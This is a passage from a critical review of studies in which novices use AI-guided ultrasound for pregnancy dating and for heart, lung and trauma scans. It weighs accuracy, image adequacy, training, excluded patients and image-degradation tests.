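The main test covered weeks 14 to 27 of pregnancy, because about 85% of women in low- and middle-income countries have their first antenatal visit by the end of that period. The software gave an estimate for all but one of the 400 women. That count includes any estimates that needed repeated sweeps, so it doesn't show how often a novice's first attempt was good enough.

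Stringer and colleagues decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent if the whole interval for the difference was within two days either way. The AI met this criterion in the first two periods. At term (37 weeks onwards), the interval was entirely above zero, so the AI was less accurate than the sonographers. They describe this result as inconclusive, which is true only of whether the loss of accuracy exceeds two days, and they advise against using the AI at term.

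An error of 11.5 days is large for a period that lasts only 28 days. If visits were spread evenly over those four weeks, answering "39 weeks" for every woman would give an average error of 7 days. Sonographers did worse than that too, but neither they nor the software knew that the women were in this period. The model may also have been trained on few scans of fetuses at term, since the systematic review *Use of artificial intelligence for gestational age estimation* (Naz, Noorani and colleagues, 2025) lists its data as covering weeks 9 to 37.

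As in the 2022 comparison by Gomes and colleagues, the AI was about as accurate as biometry, but using novices and a low-cost probe may still have reduced its accuracy. It might have been more accurate than biometry if sonographers had made the sweeps with hospital machines.

### Heavier women

The difference between the AI's error and the sonographers' was within the two-day margin in every subgroup, and Stringer and colleagues call the AI's performance consistent. But among the 97 women with a body mass index of 30 or more, the AI's error was 0.70 days larger than the sonographers' (95% interval 0.07 to 1.33). The difference among all women was only 0.16 days, so it must have averaged close to zero among the other 302.

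The AI was 0.49 days worse than the sonographers in North Carolina and 0.18 days better in Zambia. The women in North Carolina were heavier, which may explain part of the gap between the sites, but the novices and sonographers were also different. The sites also used different formulas to calculate gestational age from biometry, although applying one formula to both made no material difference.

A loss of 0.7 days would rarely change a woman's care. It might be larger in women with a body mass index of 40 or more, whom the study excluded. It's unclear what would reduce the loss. More training could help if heavier women need firmer or slower sweeps, but only a better probe would help if the signal is too weak to reach the fetus clearly.

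### A new city and less training

The study tested the model on new women and new operators but not in a new country, because its sites in Zambia and North Carolina were in the two countries that supplied the model's training data. A July 2026 study by Angelica Willis of Google Research and colleagues, covered by AuntMinnie, added Nairobi, Kenya.

Willis and colleagues also started from a model trained on sweeps from the project in Zambia and North Carolina. They adapted it using 120 women in Chicago, half for training and half for validation, and then tested it on 192 other women in Chicago and 193 in Nairobi, all between 16 and 36 weeks pregnant. The average error was 4.1 days in Chicago and 4.3 in Nairobi. Across both cities it was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 for standard clinical assessment, and the model met the non-inferiority margin of one day.

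The Nairobi result is more informative because the adaptation used no data from women in Nairobi. But AuntMinnie reports errors only for the adapted model, so we can't tell how much the adaptation helped or whether the frozen model would have passed without it. If the adaptation helped, it probably adjusted the model to something the two cities had in common, such as the type of probe, since the model did almost as well in the city it hadn't been adapted to.

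The error of 4.2 days agrees closely with the 3.2 days in the earlier study after accounting for the women's different stages of pregnancy. If the women in the study by Stringer and colleagues had been spread evenly over weeks 16 to 36, the errors in the table above would average about 4.4 days for the AI and 4.8 for the sonographers.

The two operators in Chicago received a handout, verbal instructions and a brief demonstration. Willis and colleagues then revised the training, and the three operators in Nairobi had six hours of hands-on practice. The software rejected 7.9% of sweeps in Chicago and 1.8% in Nairobi. If each woman had six sweeps and rejections were independent, about 39% of women in Chicago and 10% in Nairobi would have had at least one rejected sweep.

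More practice could plausibly explain the improvement, but with only two operators in one city and three in the other, one clumsy or careful person could account for much of it. The women may also have differed between the cities. Average error was about the same in both, so any benefit of the extra training was probably fewer repeated or lost sweeps. The rejection step may have kept poor technique from producing wrong dates.

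### Large errors behind a small average

Two methods of estimating gestational age can have the same mean absolute error but carry different risks. Suppose one method is wrong by 4 days for every woman, and another is wrong by 2 days for 90 women and by 22 days for the other 10. Both have a mean absolute error of 4 days, but only the second would lead a doctor to treat a baby as about three weeks more or less mature than it is. Doctors use gestational age to decide, for example, whether to give steroids before a premature birth.

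Stringer and colleagues make it possible to check for this, because they also report how many estimates were close to the true age:

| Weeks of pregnancy | Off by more than 7 days, AI | Off by more than 7 days, sonographer | Off by more than 14 days, AI | Off by more than 14 days, sonographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 | 9.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 28–36 | 35.6% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| 37–40 | 72.0% | 53.7% | 33.7% | 25.7% |

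In the main test, the AI was off by more than two weeks for only one woman, and so was biometry, for a different woman. Between weeks 28 and 36, however, the AI was off by that much for about one woman in 12, even though it did better than the sonographers on every measure. For a clinic that sees many women for the first time at this stage, the AI's advantage over biometry does not mean that its dates are reliable.

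Global Health Labs' *AI-enabled obstetric ultrasound (OBUS)* (2025), a slide deck on open models built on the same project's data, gives an error of 3.88 ± 3.33 days for sweeps by novices. If 3.33 is a standard deviation, the root-mean-square error is √(3.88² + 3.33²), or 5.1 days. If the errors are also normally distributed around zero, about one woman in 20 would get a date that is wrong by more than ten days.

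Pooling studies gives even less idea of the risk to one patient. Naz and colleagues combined four blind-sweep studies and got a mean absolute error of 2.55 days, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 5.23. This kind of error can't be negative, so the interval suggests that one pooled average doesn't suit these studies. The four studies' results also differed far more than chance would explain. Only one of the 17 studies in the review came solely from a poorer country, and 16 didn't give enough detail to judge whether the way researchers ran the AI had biased the results. The review's search ended in June 2023, before either of the newer studies appeared.

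### Pregnancies that a novice can't rule out

Besides the heaviest women, Stringer and colleagues excluded women carrying twins, those with a known major fetal anomaly, and those with a medical or social condition that would have made taking part unsafe or the data hard to interpret. They note that the study wasn't designed to test the tool in women with high blood pressure or diabetes, conditions that can make dating less accurate.

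These exclusions are normal for a first study, but they depended on a sonographer's scan to establish that each woman was carrying a single living fetus before she could join. A midwife who has the AI because there is no sonographer won't have this information, and she can't notice a second head on the screen if the software hides the image.

Global Health Labs trained its dating model only on uncomplicated single pregnancies, so how the model would date a twin pregnancy is hard to predict. Its separate model for detecting twins had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 94.6%. If 20 of every 1,000 women were carrying twins, that model would find about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 53 women with one fetus. The developers ranked several versions of the model on the same scans that produced these figures, so the true figures may be slightly worse. Even so, checking for twins before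 dating seems safer than assuming that every pregnancy is single.

### What the AI is compared with

A method can also look accurate because the one it is compared with is inaccurate. Biometry estimates gestational age less accurately at 34 weeks than at 20, because healthy fetuses of the same age differ more in size by then. Enrolling more women late in pregnancy therefore makes it easier for an AI to match biometry.

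Many clinics have no biometry, so for them the better comparison is with the methods they use now. Stringer and colleagues made this comparison for weeks 14 to 27 of pregnancy. The average error was 7.4 days for dating by the last menstrual period, 7.1 days for dating by the height of the uterus, and 3.2 days for the AI. The size of the error also varied much more for the last menstrual period, where the standard error implies a standard deviation of about 10 days, compared with less than 3 for the AI.

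The AI's advantage over dating by last menstrual period could be larger in an ordinary clinic. Every woman in this study had come for care before 14 weeks, and only 5.8% couldn't recall the date of their last period. Naz and colleagues cite research in which 45% of pregnant women were unsure of it. In the earlier Zambian test, dating by last period had an error of 17.4 days. Accurate reference dating requires an early scan, so studies like this one tend to enrol women who come for care early, and they may remember their dates better than the women the AI would help most.

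### A larger study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa

A study in three African countries should fill some of these gaps. Swarray Deen, McDougall and colleagues published its protocol, *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, in September 2026, without results. They plan to enrol 969 women at 13 health facilities, from large referral hospitals to midwife-run units. Midwives with one day of training will make six sweeps using ScanNav FetalCheck, a commercial system now owned by GE HealthCare, at 11 to 13 weeks of pregnancy and again on a random date between 14 and 27 weeks.

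The developers trained this model on more than two million images from over 75,000 women in Australia, India and the UK. On stored images from the same three countries, its average error was 1.7 days at 14 to 18 weeks and 2.8 days at 18 to 24 weeks. The African study will test whether the model remains accurate with both a new population and novice operators, but it won't separate their effects.

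The study will accept women of any weight and women with twins, but will still exclude pregnancies with known major anomalies. If 1 to 2% of pregnancies are multiple, the study will include only about 10 to 20 multiple pregnancies, enough to reveal a gross failure but too few to measure accuracy.

Sonographers and midwives will use the same handheld probe, the GE Vscan Air, so any difference between their results can't come from the sonographer having a better machine, as it could in Zambia and North Carolina. The disadvantage is that the sonographers' scans, which serve as the reference standard, also come from the handheld probe. To protect the quality of these scans, each sonographer must submit 20 sample images and can take part only if more than 80% pass an expert review.

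Swarray Deen and colleagues will report limits of agreement, which show the spread of individual errors, and have chosen a sample large enough to estimate these limits separately in each country. They will also measure how well the AI identifies women who are less than 20 weeks pregnant. Women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure, should ideally start taking aspirin before 20 weeks.

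That last test will be easy to do well on, because most women are nowhere near the 20-week cut-off. When visits are spread evenly over a period, the share of women a method puts on the wrong side of a cut-off is roughly its average error divided by the length of the period. An average error of 3.2 days over 98 days gives about 3%. The error rate among women within a week of the cut-off would be more informative.

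Other details of the protocol could favour either method. The sonographer learns the gestational age at the first visit, and the protocol doesn't mention hiding it at the second. Knowing it may bias the sonographer's later measurements towards the expected value, which would make biometry look more accurate. The main analysis will also exclude women without an AI result and scans whose reference images fail the quality review. These are probably the harder scans, so the share of women who get an AI result will matter as much as the average error.

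At the first visit, the AI's error will include the reference's own error, because researchers will compare it with a single sonographer's measurement. Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, dealt with this problem by having two experienced sonographers measure each fetus without seeing each other's results. In simplified form, if all the errors are independent, then

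variance of (AI − sonographer) = σ_A² + σ_S²

variance of (sonographer 1 − sonographer 2) = 2σ_S²

Here σ_A and σ_S are the standard deviations of the AI's and a sonographer's errors. Suppose the differences between the AI and a sonographer have a standard deviation of 3 days, and those between the two sonographers have a standard deviation of 2 days. Then σ_S² is 2, σ_A² is 9 − 2 = 7, and the AI's own error has a standard deviation of about 2.6 days. This correction removes the sonographer's measurement error but not the effect of natural variation in fetal size. A fetus that is large for its age will look older to both sonographers, and probably to the AI.

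### Novice heart scans

Heart scans are harder to simplify than pregnancy scans because the software needs particular views of the heart, which novices can't find just by following a fixed path across the skin. In *Point-of-care AI-enhanced novice echocardiography for screening heart failure (PANES-HF)* (Huang, Koh and colleagues, 2024), the novice was a study coordinator in Singapore who trained for two weeks. AI guidance on her handheld probe showed her how to move it and displayed a green light when the view was good enough. Us2.ai, the software from the Glasgow study, then calculated the ejection fraction.

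She scanned 100 patients with known or suspected heart failure. For the reference standard, sonographers scanned the same patients with a hospital machine, and cardiologists interpreted the scans. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Novice with AI | Ejection fraction below 50% | 50% or above |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as low | 22 | 6 |
| Cleared | 4 | 64 |
| No result | 1 | 3 |

Sensitivity was 84.6% and specificity 91.4% among the 96 patients with a result. Counting the one sick patient without a result as missed lowers sensitivity to 81.5%. The small number of sick patients is a larger source of uncertainty, as the 95% interval for the 84.6% sensitivity is about 65% to 96%.

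These results do not show that this novice did better than the Glasgow experts, whose handheld scans gave a result for only 61% of patients and had a sensitivity of 61%. The Singapore patients were younger, with an average age of 61 compared with a median of 77 in Glasgow. The novice also took almost 13 minutes to collect up to seven views. The two sensitivities refer to different conditions, since the Glasgow definition of a low ejection fraction included only values of 40% or less.

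The patients also differed from those a family doctor would want to screen. All had come to a national heart centre for a scan, and 40% had a history of heart failure. Of the patients the AI flagged, 79% had a low ejection fraction. At the same sensitivity and specificity, that figure would be about 52% in a clinic where 10% of patients had a low ejection fraction.

Huang and colleagues compare their median error of 6.0 percentage points with average errors of 6 to 10 points in earlier studies that used sonographers' scans. Their average error was 7.7 points, which is still within the earlier range but compares less favourably. The novice became much faster over her first 40 patients, but accuracy didn't change noticeably. Since she made all the novice scans, the study can't show whether other people would do as well after two weeks.

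Gallant, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, took the opposite approach, with many novices and few patients. They gave 30 medical students, graduate students and junior doctors two hours of training, then had them scan 10 intensive-care patients with a handheld probe and AI guidance. An expert could give verbal help after five minutes, but nearly all the scans finished sooner. The AI could measure the ejection fraction from 57 of the novices' 60 attempts at a view.

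*AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* cites this study's sensitivity of 56–70%, which comes from a group of 65 patients. An expert sonographer, not a novice, scanned them with the same probe and AI that the novices used. Using the view from beside the breastbone, the AI found 15 of the 27 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The novices scanned ten other patients, and only two had an ejection fraction that low, far too few to measure sensitivity.

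The ten patients are more useful for finding where the errors came from, because the expert and several novices scanned each of them with the same probe and AI. The expert and novices generally got similar results, even when both were far from the conventional measurement. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the readings that reflects real differences between patients, was 0.88 for one view and 0.90 for the other, but these figures are uncertain, with intervals reaching down to 0.57 and 0.67. Some comparisons also used the average of the novices' readings, which can hide disagreement between individuals.

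This suggests that the AI or the probe caused more of the error than the novices did. If so, changing how the clinic uses the AI's output might find more of the missed patients than further operator training, which would do little. The software gives a range as well as a single value, and when Gallant and colleagues averaged the lower ends of the ranges from the two views, sensitivity rose to 70% with a specificity of 82%. They chose this rule after trying several on the same 65 patients, so it needs testing on new ones.

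## Studies of whether guided novices obtain usable images

The accuracy studies scored the final result, so a wrong answer could have come from a poor image or from poor analysis of a good one. In other studies, novices scan patients with AI guidance on how to move the probe, and experts then judge only whether the images are good enough to read. These studies are a good test of whether novices can find the views that a heart scan needs, but they can't show whether software would reach the right diagnosis from those views.

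### How the software guides the probe

*Utility of a deep-learning algorithm to guide novices to acquire echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, Caption Guidance. It uses only the live ultrasound image and has no sensor to track the probe. Ten times a second, a network estimates whether the image is good enough for diagnosis, how far the probe is from the position that should give the best image, and which movement would bring it closer. The distance has six dimensions because the probe can move along three axes and rotate about three.

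To train the network, the developers had 15 sonographers scan people with a range of body sizes and heart conditions. This produced more than five million data points linking the probe's location and angle to the resulting image. Experts added about 500,000 labels for image quality and for the movements that would improve it.

The operator gets a picture of the target view and a rough starting point on the chest. An on-screen meter rises as the probe nears the right position, so the operator can search by trial and error. Once the network recognises the anatomy, it can also display one of 81 instructions, such as to rotate the probe slowly anticlockwise. If the meter stays above a threshold for at least two seconds, the software saves the clip. After two minutes without success, the operator can save the best two seconds so far.

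The developers set the threshold high so the software would accept few bad images, but it also rejects some usable ones. The nurses in the trial often had to save the best clip instead, and most of those clips were still good enough to read.

### A readable image and a correct diagnosis

An image that a cardiologist can read may still be unusable for software. In Glasgow, the AI returned an ejection fraction for fewer handheld scans than human readers did. The gap was much smaller in *Smarter FoCUS* (2026), in which novices with four hours of training scanned 496 adults using a handheld probe and AI guidance. The images were adequate for the AI in 95% of cases and for experts in 97.4%, according to DAIC (2026), which was covering an announcement by the guidance software's maker.

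Even when the software returns a result, it may be wrong. In the intensive-care study by Gallant and colleagues, the AI missed many weak hearts even when an expert did the scanning. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, also warns about the best-known result from Narang and colleagues, 98.8% adequacy. That figure is the share of scans that experts judged good enough for a few visual questions, and it doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy or benefit to patients.

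### Eight nurses and 240 patients

Narang and colleagues recruited eight nurses with no ultrasound experience at two US hospitals. After a one-hour lecture and nine practice scans, each nurse scanned 30 patients, recording ten views of each heart. Sonographers scanned the same patients without guidance. Five cardiologists reviewed the recordings, and a scan counted as adequate for a clinical question if at least three of them thought they could answer it.

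The nurses' scans were adequate for judging the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients. They were adequate to check for fluid around the heart in the same percentage of patients, and to judge the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. For eight of the ten questions, the scans were adequate in more than 90% of patients. The exceptions were the tricuspid valve (83.3%) and the width of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body (57.5%).

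The 95% interval for that last figure runs from 41.5% to 73.5%. If the 240 scans had been independent, it would have been about 51% to 64%. The interval is wider because it accounts for differences between nurses, which suggests that some were much better than others at finding the vein.

Scans were adequate for judging the right ventricle's size in all patients with a body mass index below 25, but in only 85% of those with an index of 30 or more.

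Narang and colleagues also compared the cardiologists' readings of the two sets of scans, which comes closer to testing diagnosis. The table covers only patients whose nurse and sonographer scans were both adequate to answer the question.

| Finding | Patients with it on the sonographer's scan | Of whom also on the nurse's scan | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged left ventricle | 27 | 19 | 95.7% |
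| Reduced left ventricular function | 42 | 37 | 96.6% |
| Enlarged right ventricle | 12 | 11 | 92.5% |
| Enlarged left atrium | 52 | 32 | 86.9% |

Overall agreement is high mainly because most patients had normal readings on both scans. Eight of the 27 enlarged left ventricles looked normal or borderline on the nurses' scans, although the cardiologists had considered those scans good enough to judge. Some of these disagreements may be ordinary variation in how cardiologists read borderline hearts. The study didn't include a second sonographer's scan of each patient, which would have shown how common such variation is.

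The nurses in this study used a Terason uSmart 3200t Plus, a portable system with its own graphics processor, although *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* lists the study as handheld. The developers had also made compact versions of the software for handheld devices, but the trial didn't test them.

### The same design with a handheld probe

In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with a Clarius handheld probe and different guidance software, HeartFocus. Eight nurses, four in Bordeaux and four in New York, had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients. Each then scanned 30 patients. An expert scanned the same patients without guidance, and five cardiologists judged the recordings without knowing who had made them.

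All 240 of the nurses' scans were adequate for the four main questions (the size and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle, and fluid around the heart). The trial's target was an adequacy rate whose confidence interval lay entirely above 80%. Although the trial is labelled a non-inferiority study, its design included no limit on how much worse than the experts the nurses could be.

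The differences between nurses and experts are easier to see in single views:

| View or question | Nurses | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long view from beside the breastbone | 97.5% | 100% |
| Four-chamber view from the apex | 96.2% | 100% |
| Two-chamber view from the apex | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| Width of the inferior vena cava | 78.3% | 98.3% |

The apex is the heart's lower tip, which operators image from the left side of the chest. A failed two-chamber view rarely matters for the main questions, because several of the other nine clips also show the left ventricle. It would matter more for software that requires that view.

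Trost and colleagues conclude that obesity didn't affect scan quality. That holds for the main questions, but the two-chamber view was adequate in 87% of patients with a body mass index below 25 and 74% of those at 30 or above. With only 50 patients in the heavier group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also had a smaller share of obese patients than the earlier trial (21% compared with 33%), which may have helped its overall results. However, scans of the right ventricle were adequate in all 50 of its obese patients, compared with 85% in the earlier trial, so patients' weight doesn't fully explain the better results.

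How a clip was saved was a good guide to its quality. The software saved 67.4% of the clips automatically, and 99.7% of these were good enough to read. The figure was 93.9% when a nurse saved the best clip so far and 40.5% when a nurse recorded manually. Manual recordings made up about a ninth of all clips but about four fifths of the inadequate ones, so a clinic could catch most inadequate clips by checking the manual recordings.

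DESKi, which makes HeartFocus, funded the trial and employs several of the researchers, two of whom are co-owners. Blinding the cardiologists reduces the risk of bias in their ratings. The trial's main limitation is that no novices scanned without guidance, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result comes from the software and how much from the training. The trial by Narang and colleagues has the same limitation.

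### Comparing novices with and without guidance

The trauma ultrasound study *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment* (Chiu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) randomised 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians in Taiwan to scan with or without AI guidance. None had used ultrasound before. They had three minutes per person scanned to record one view of the space between the liver and the right kidney, where blood collects after an injury.

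Three experts rated the images from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher counted as acceptable. With guidance, 126 of 150 scans (84%) were acceptable, compared with 102 of 150 (68%) without it. Guidance added about 14 seconds per scan, mostly in the first few rounds.

This is good evidence that guidance helps, but the size of the benefit may not carry over to patients. All 30 operators scanned the same ten healthy volunteers, none of whom was obese. The software was also simpler than Caption Guidance. It displayed a quality score and a prompt to hold the probe still when it was in the right place, but no instructions for moving it. The unguided novices also did fairly well, with at least three quarters of their scans scoring 3 or more. That is the usual pass mark in the heart studies, although the two scales may not be equivalent.

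Trials of heart scanning also suggest that guidance helps novices. *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* describes a trial by Karni and colleagues in which 48 medical students tried to find views from the apex. They succeeded 88% of the time with guidance and 76% without it, and guidance added 53 seconds to the examination.

Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) found in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* that the software saved time instead. According to an earlier version, *Limited Echocardiogram Acquisition by Clinicians Aided with Deep Learning*, clinicians with the AI features took a median of 152 seconds to record five views, compared with 266 seconds for those without, and their images scored higher. These results came two weeks into the trial, so guidance may slow people down at first and speed them up once they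 are used to it. But every scan was of the same person, so the trial didn't test how well either group would do with a new patient.

### Guided lung scans

Lung scans need different guidance from heart scans. Software can work out the probe's position from a heart image because each heart view is a precise slice through a complex structure. A lung scan has no single target slice, and the operator explores eight zones of the chest. The software tested by Baloescu, Bailitz, Cheema and colleagues (2025) therefore labels landmarks on the screen, such as the lung's lining and the shadows of the ribs, and calculates a quality score from them. It also records automatically when it detects B-lines, bright vertical streaks that can indicate fluid in the lung.

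*Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* reports that 98.3% of 176 guided scans were of diagnostic quality. The rate for experts scanning without AI was 1.7 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.6 points lower to 5.0 points higher. The patients had an average body mass index of 31, so the result didn't depend on choosing thin people.

The title is slightly misleading, because four of the 21 operators were physicians with experience of lung ultrasound, and they did 38 of the scans. The other 17, mostly nurses and medical assistants, had 2.5 hours of supervised practice. Only three scans failed in the whole study, so at least 135 of the 138 scans by the less experienced staff (97.8%) were good enough.

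The physicians were much faster, however. AuntMinnie's *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users* gives average times of 10.8 minutes for physicians and 18 minutes for the others. In a busy clinic, that seven-minute difference might matter more than one or two points in image quality.

### Rural Australia

*Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results, using data from a randomised trial in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. Six nurses, two doctors and two Aboriginal health workers, none with earlier training in heart ultrasound, scanned 181 patients who had trouble exercising or suspected valve disease.

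A window is a place on the chest from which ultrasound can reach the heart, and each window gives several views. Wright and colleagues counted a window as diagnostic if at least half of its views scored 3 or more on a five-point scale from the American College of Emergency Physicians. The window beside the breastbone was diagnostic in 131 patients (72%), the apical window in 99 (55%), and both in 81 (45%). The paper's summary box gives 78% for the window beside the breastbone and 52% for the apical window, which don't match these counts.

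Larger patients were harder to scan from the apex. The odds ratio for a diagnostic apical window was 0.16 per extra square metre of body surface area, but a square metre is a very large difference between adults. For a patient 0.3 m² (about one standard deviation) larger than average, the chance of a diagnostic window would fall from about 55% to 41%.

The guidance software came from the same company as in the trial by Narang and colleagues, so a different product is unlikely to explain the gap. It ran on a desktop ultrasound system, so cheap hardware can't explain the low figures either, but we can also infer little from the study about how these operators would do with a handheld probe.

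### Why the rural results were lower

It is tempting to blame the rural setting, but the studies also differ in other ways:

| | Narang and colleagues | Trost and colleagues | Wright and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 61 | 63 | 65 |
| Obese patients | 33% | 21% | 25% |
| Training | One-hour lecture, nine practice scans | Half a day, up to nine practice patients | Online modules, one day in person |
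| Scans per operator | 30 | 30 | Very uneven |
| Who judged the images | Majority of five cardiologists | Majority of five cardiologists | One sonographer |
| What had to be adequate | Enough of the scan to answer a question | Enough of the scan to answer a question | At least half the views from a window |

The patients' age and weight don't explain the gap. Obesity was more common in the first hospital trial than in rural Australia. High blood pressure, which was associated with poorer images in Wright's study, was about equally common in both groups (61% and 57%).

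The scoring rules explain some of the difference between the rural and hospital results. One good window is often enough to judge the left ventricle's size, and the published counts imply that 149 of the 181 rural patients (82%) had at least one. That 82% is a fairer comparison with the hospital trials' 98.8% and 100% than 72% or 55% is.

Majority voting also raises the pass rates in the hospital trials. If each of five cardiologists independently had a 70% chance of passing a scan, at least three would pass it 84% of the time. In practice, readers tend to doubt the same scans, so the real increase is probably smaller.

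But part of the gap is probably real. An off-site cardiologist could measure the left ventricle on images taken from beside the breastbone in only 125 of the rural patients (69%). *Real time artificial intelligence based guidance* (2023), a hospital study by Mor-Avi and colleagues, reported that measurements were possible on 83% of novices' images. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different views for their measurements.

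Wright and colleagues suggest that their operators did worse because they worked outside a cardiology department, without sonographers and specialists nearby to learn from. The operators could ask for feedback, including live help by video, but the researchers didn't standardise this support or record how much each site used. The explanation is plausible, but low scores also occur in hospitals. In a study by Mears and colleagues, cited by Wright and colleagues, 42 operators had a ten-minute lesson and then scanned patients with acute brain injuries in intensive care, and only 51% of their views from beside the breastbone were interpretable.

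An inexpensive next step would be to have a panel of five cardiologists score the stored Australian recordings using the hospital trials' rules. Any remaining gap between the Australian and hospital results would have to come from differences in the patients, the operators or their support.

### Whether experience improves the images

Wright and colleagues looked for a learning curve with three comparisons, each adjusted for the patient's sex, body size and blood pressure. The odds that both windows were diagnostic were 2.9 times as high from an operator's 11th scan onwards as in the first ten. They were 3.6 times as high for operators who did at least 20 scans as for those who did fewer, and 3.9 times as high for doctors as for other staff.

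These may all be nearly the same comparison. The two doctors did 110 scans between them, but everyone who did 20 or more scans did only 96 in total, so one doctor must have done fewer than 20 and the other at least 91. That leaves at most five of the 96 scans, too few for anyone else to have done 20 or more. If the published counts are right, the "experienced operators" were a single doctor who did 96 scans, and the other doctor did 14.

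Wright and colleagues then fitted a model that gave each operator a separate baseline, since scans by the same person tend to be alike. Experience and profession no longer clearly predicted image quality. The odds ratio was 0.71 for scan count on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.48 to 1.06) and 0.47 for doctors (0.10 to 2.21). Both estimates had reversed, from an association with better images to one with worse images. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because experience and profession overlapped heavily.

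The study therefore doesn't show that practice improved anyone's images, but it doesn't rule that out. Its best-supported finding is that results varied between operators. Wright and colleagues still conclude that the learning curve seems longer than in hospitals, and they suggest training "super users" at each site. Having one capable person do most of the scans could be sensible even if that person was good from the start.

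*Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography* (Schissel, Trotzky and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. In this secondary analysis of a multicentre trial, nine novices had eight hours of training and then scanned 159 patients with a handheld device and AI guidance. Three blinded experts scored the 954 images, and 97.7% reached the pass mark of 3. Every operator's average was at least 3. Average scores fell only slightly with body mass index, from 4.40 in patients with an index of 18 to 24 to 4.07 in those above 30. UltraSight, which makes the guidance software, promoted the results as showing diagnostic-quality images after one day of training (UltraSight, 2026).

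The 97.7% counts single images, whereas the rural study's 45% requires at least half the views from both windows to pass, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap in skill. The novices in the multicentre trial still clearly got better images, because a rural patient's apical window counted as non-diagnostic only if about half of its views failed.

Improvement is hard to detect when nearly every image is adequate from the start. In the trial by Narang and colleagues, scans were adequate for assessing the right ventricle in 95% of each nurse's first ten, 90% of the next ten and 92.5% of the last ten. Trost and colleagues also found high quality from the beginning. But their nurses had already practised on up to nine patients, and the nurses in the Narang trial had done nine practice scans, so any rapid improvement during practice would not appear in the results.

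Novices can become faster without becoming more accurate, as the Singapore novice did. Huang and colleagues defined that novice's learning curve by scan time alone. A clinic planning its training needs to know about both speed and accuracy, and would learn most from a study that scored each operator's images from the first practice scan.

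## Deliberate image degradation and automatic shift detection

The studies described so far needed new patients, new diagnoses or both. Developers can also run two cheaper tests. They can deliberately degrade good existing images that already have diagnoses and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They can also test whether unlabelled images from a clinic differ from the training images, which requires no expert diagnoses.

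### Degrading good images

In a degradation test, the patients, diseases and labels stay the same, so any change in accuracy must come from the degradation. Developers can also study one problem at a time, whereas a real device usually changes several things at once.

| Problem in the clinic | How to imitate it |
|---|---|
| Unsteady hand or poor focus | Blur, by averaging each pixel with its neighbours |
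| Weak signal | Add random noise |
| Cheap sensor | Shrink the image and enlarge it again |
| Wrong gain | Raise or lower the brightness, cutting off at black and white |
| Poor framing | Crop the image or move it off centre |
| A view the novice couldn't find | Delete that clip from the examination |

Ultrasound also needs degradations of its own. Echoes from deep tissue are weaker, especially in heavier patients, and Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026), in *EchoJEPA*, imitate this by darkening the picture from top to bottom:

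I′(x, y) = I(x, y) · max(0, 1 − α · y/H)

I is the original brightness, y is the distance from the top of the picture, H is the picture's height, and α sets the severity. When α is 0.7, the bottom edge keeps 30% of its brightness. The formula is only an approximation because ultrasound machines display echoes on a logarithmic scale. A real loss of signal therefore subtracts from the brightness and can turn faint structures black, whereas the formula only dims them.

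Speckle, the grainy texture of ultrasound, is also hard to imitate. Adding separate noise to every pixel makes the grain too fine, so *US-JEPA* (2026) smooths the noise first and makes the grains larger at higher severities.

Simulated missing views should follow the pattern of real failures. In the trial by Trost and colleagues, nurses failed to get an adequate two-chamber view more often in obese patients than in thinner ones. Deleting that view at random would spread the failures evenly across patients and hide some of the harm to heavier ones.

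### Plotting accuracy against severity

Developers should run the model at several levels of image degradation and plot accuracy against severity, because testing at only one level reveals little. Orzeł-Łomozik, Łomozik and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, did this for networks that recognise which of four views a heart scan shows. On undegraded images, their two main networks were right about 85% of the time. Accuracy fell almost linearly as they lengthened the blur, to 50% and 55% at 20 pixels.

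An artificial shadow covering a tenth of the picture's width lowered accuracy to 72–74%, and widening it to 70% of the picture lowered accuracy only to between 65% and 70%. The shadow's unfamiliar look may therefore have caused more errors than its hiding of anatomy. If so, the curve overstates the harm from small real shadows. The test set had only about 43 clips, so small differences between the networks mean little.

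Orzeł-Łomozik and colleagues found that speckle was the most damaging type of degradation, but their paper gives two different upper limits for its strength, about 3 and about 0.20. They considered anything above 0.20 unrealistic, so it is unclear whether the collapse in accuracy came from speckle that a clinic would encounter.

Munim and colleagues tested several models that estimate ejection fraction. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The last column is the average over three levels of darkening and three of shadow.

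| Model | Original images | Strongest darkening | Average rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoJEPA-G | 3.97 | 4.17 | 2.3% |
| PanEcho | 5.10 | 5.46 | 3.7% |
| EchoPrime | 4.87 | 5.91 | 16.8% |
| EchoMAE-L | 8.52 | 8.58 | 0.5% |

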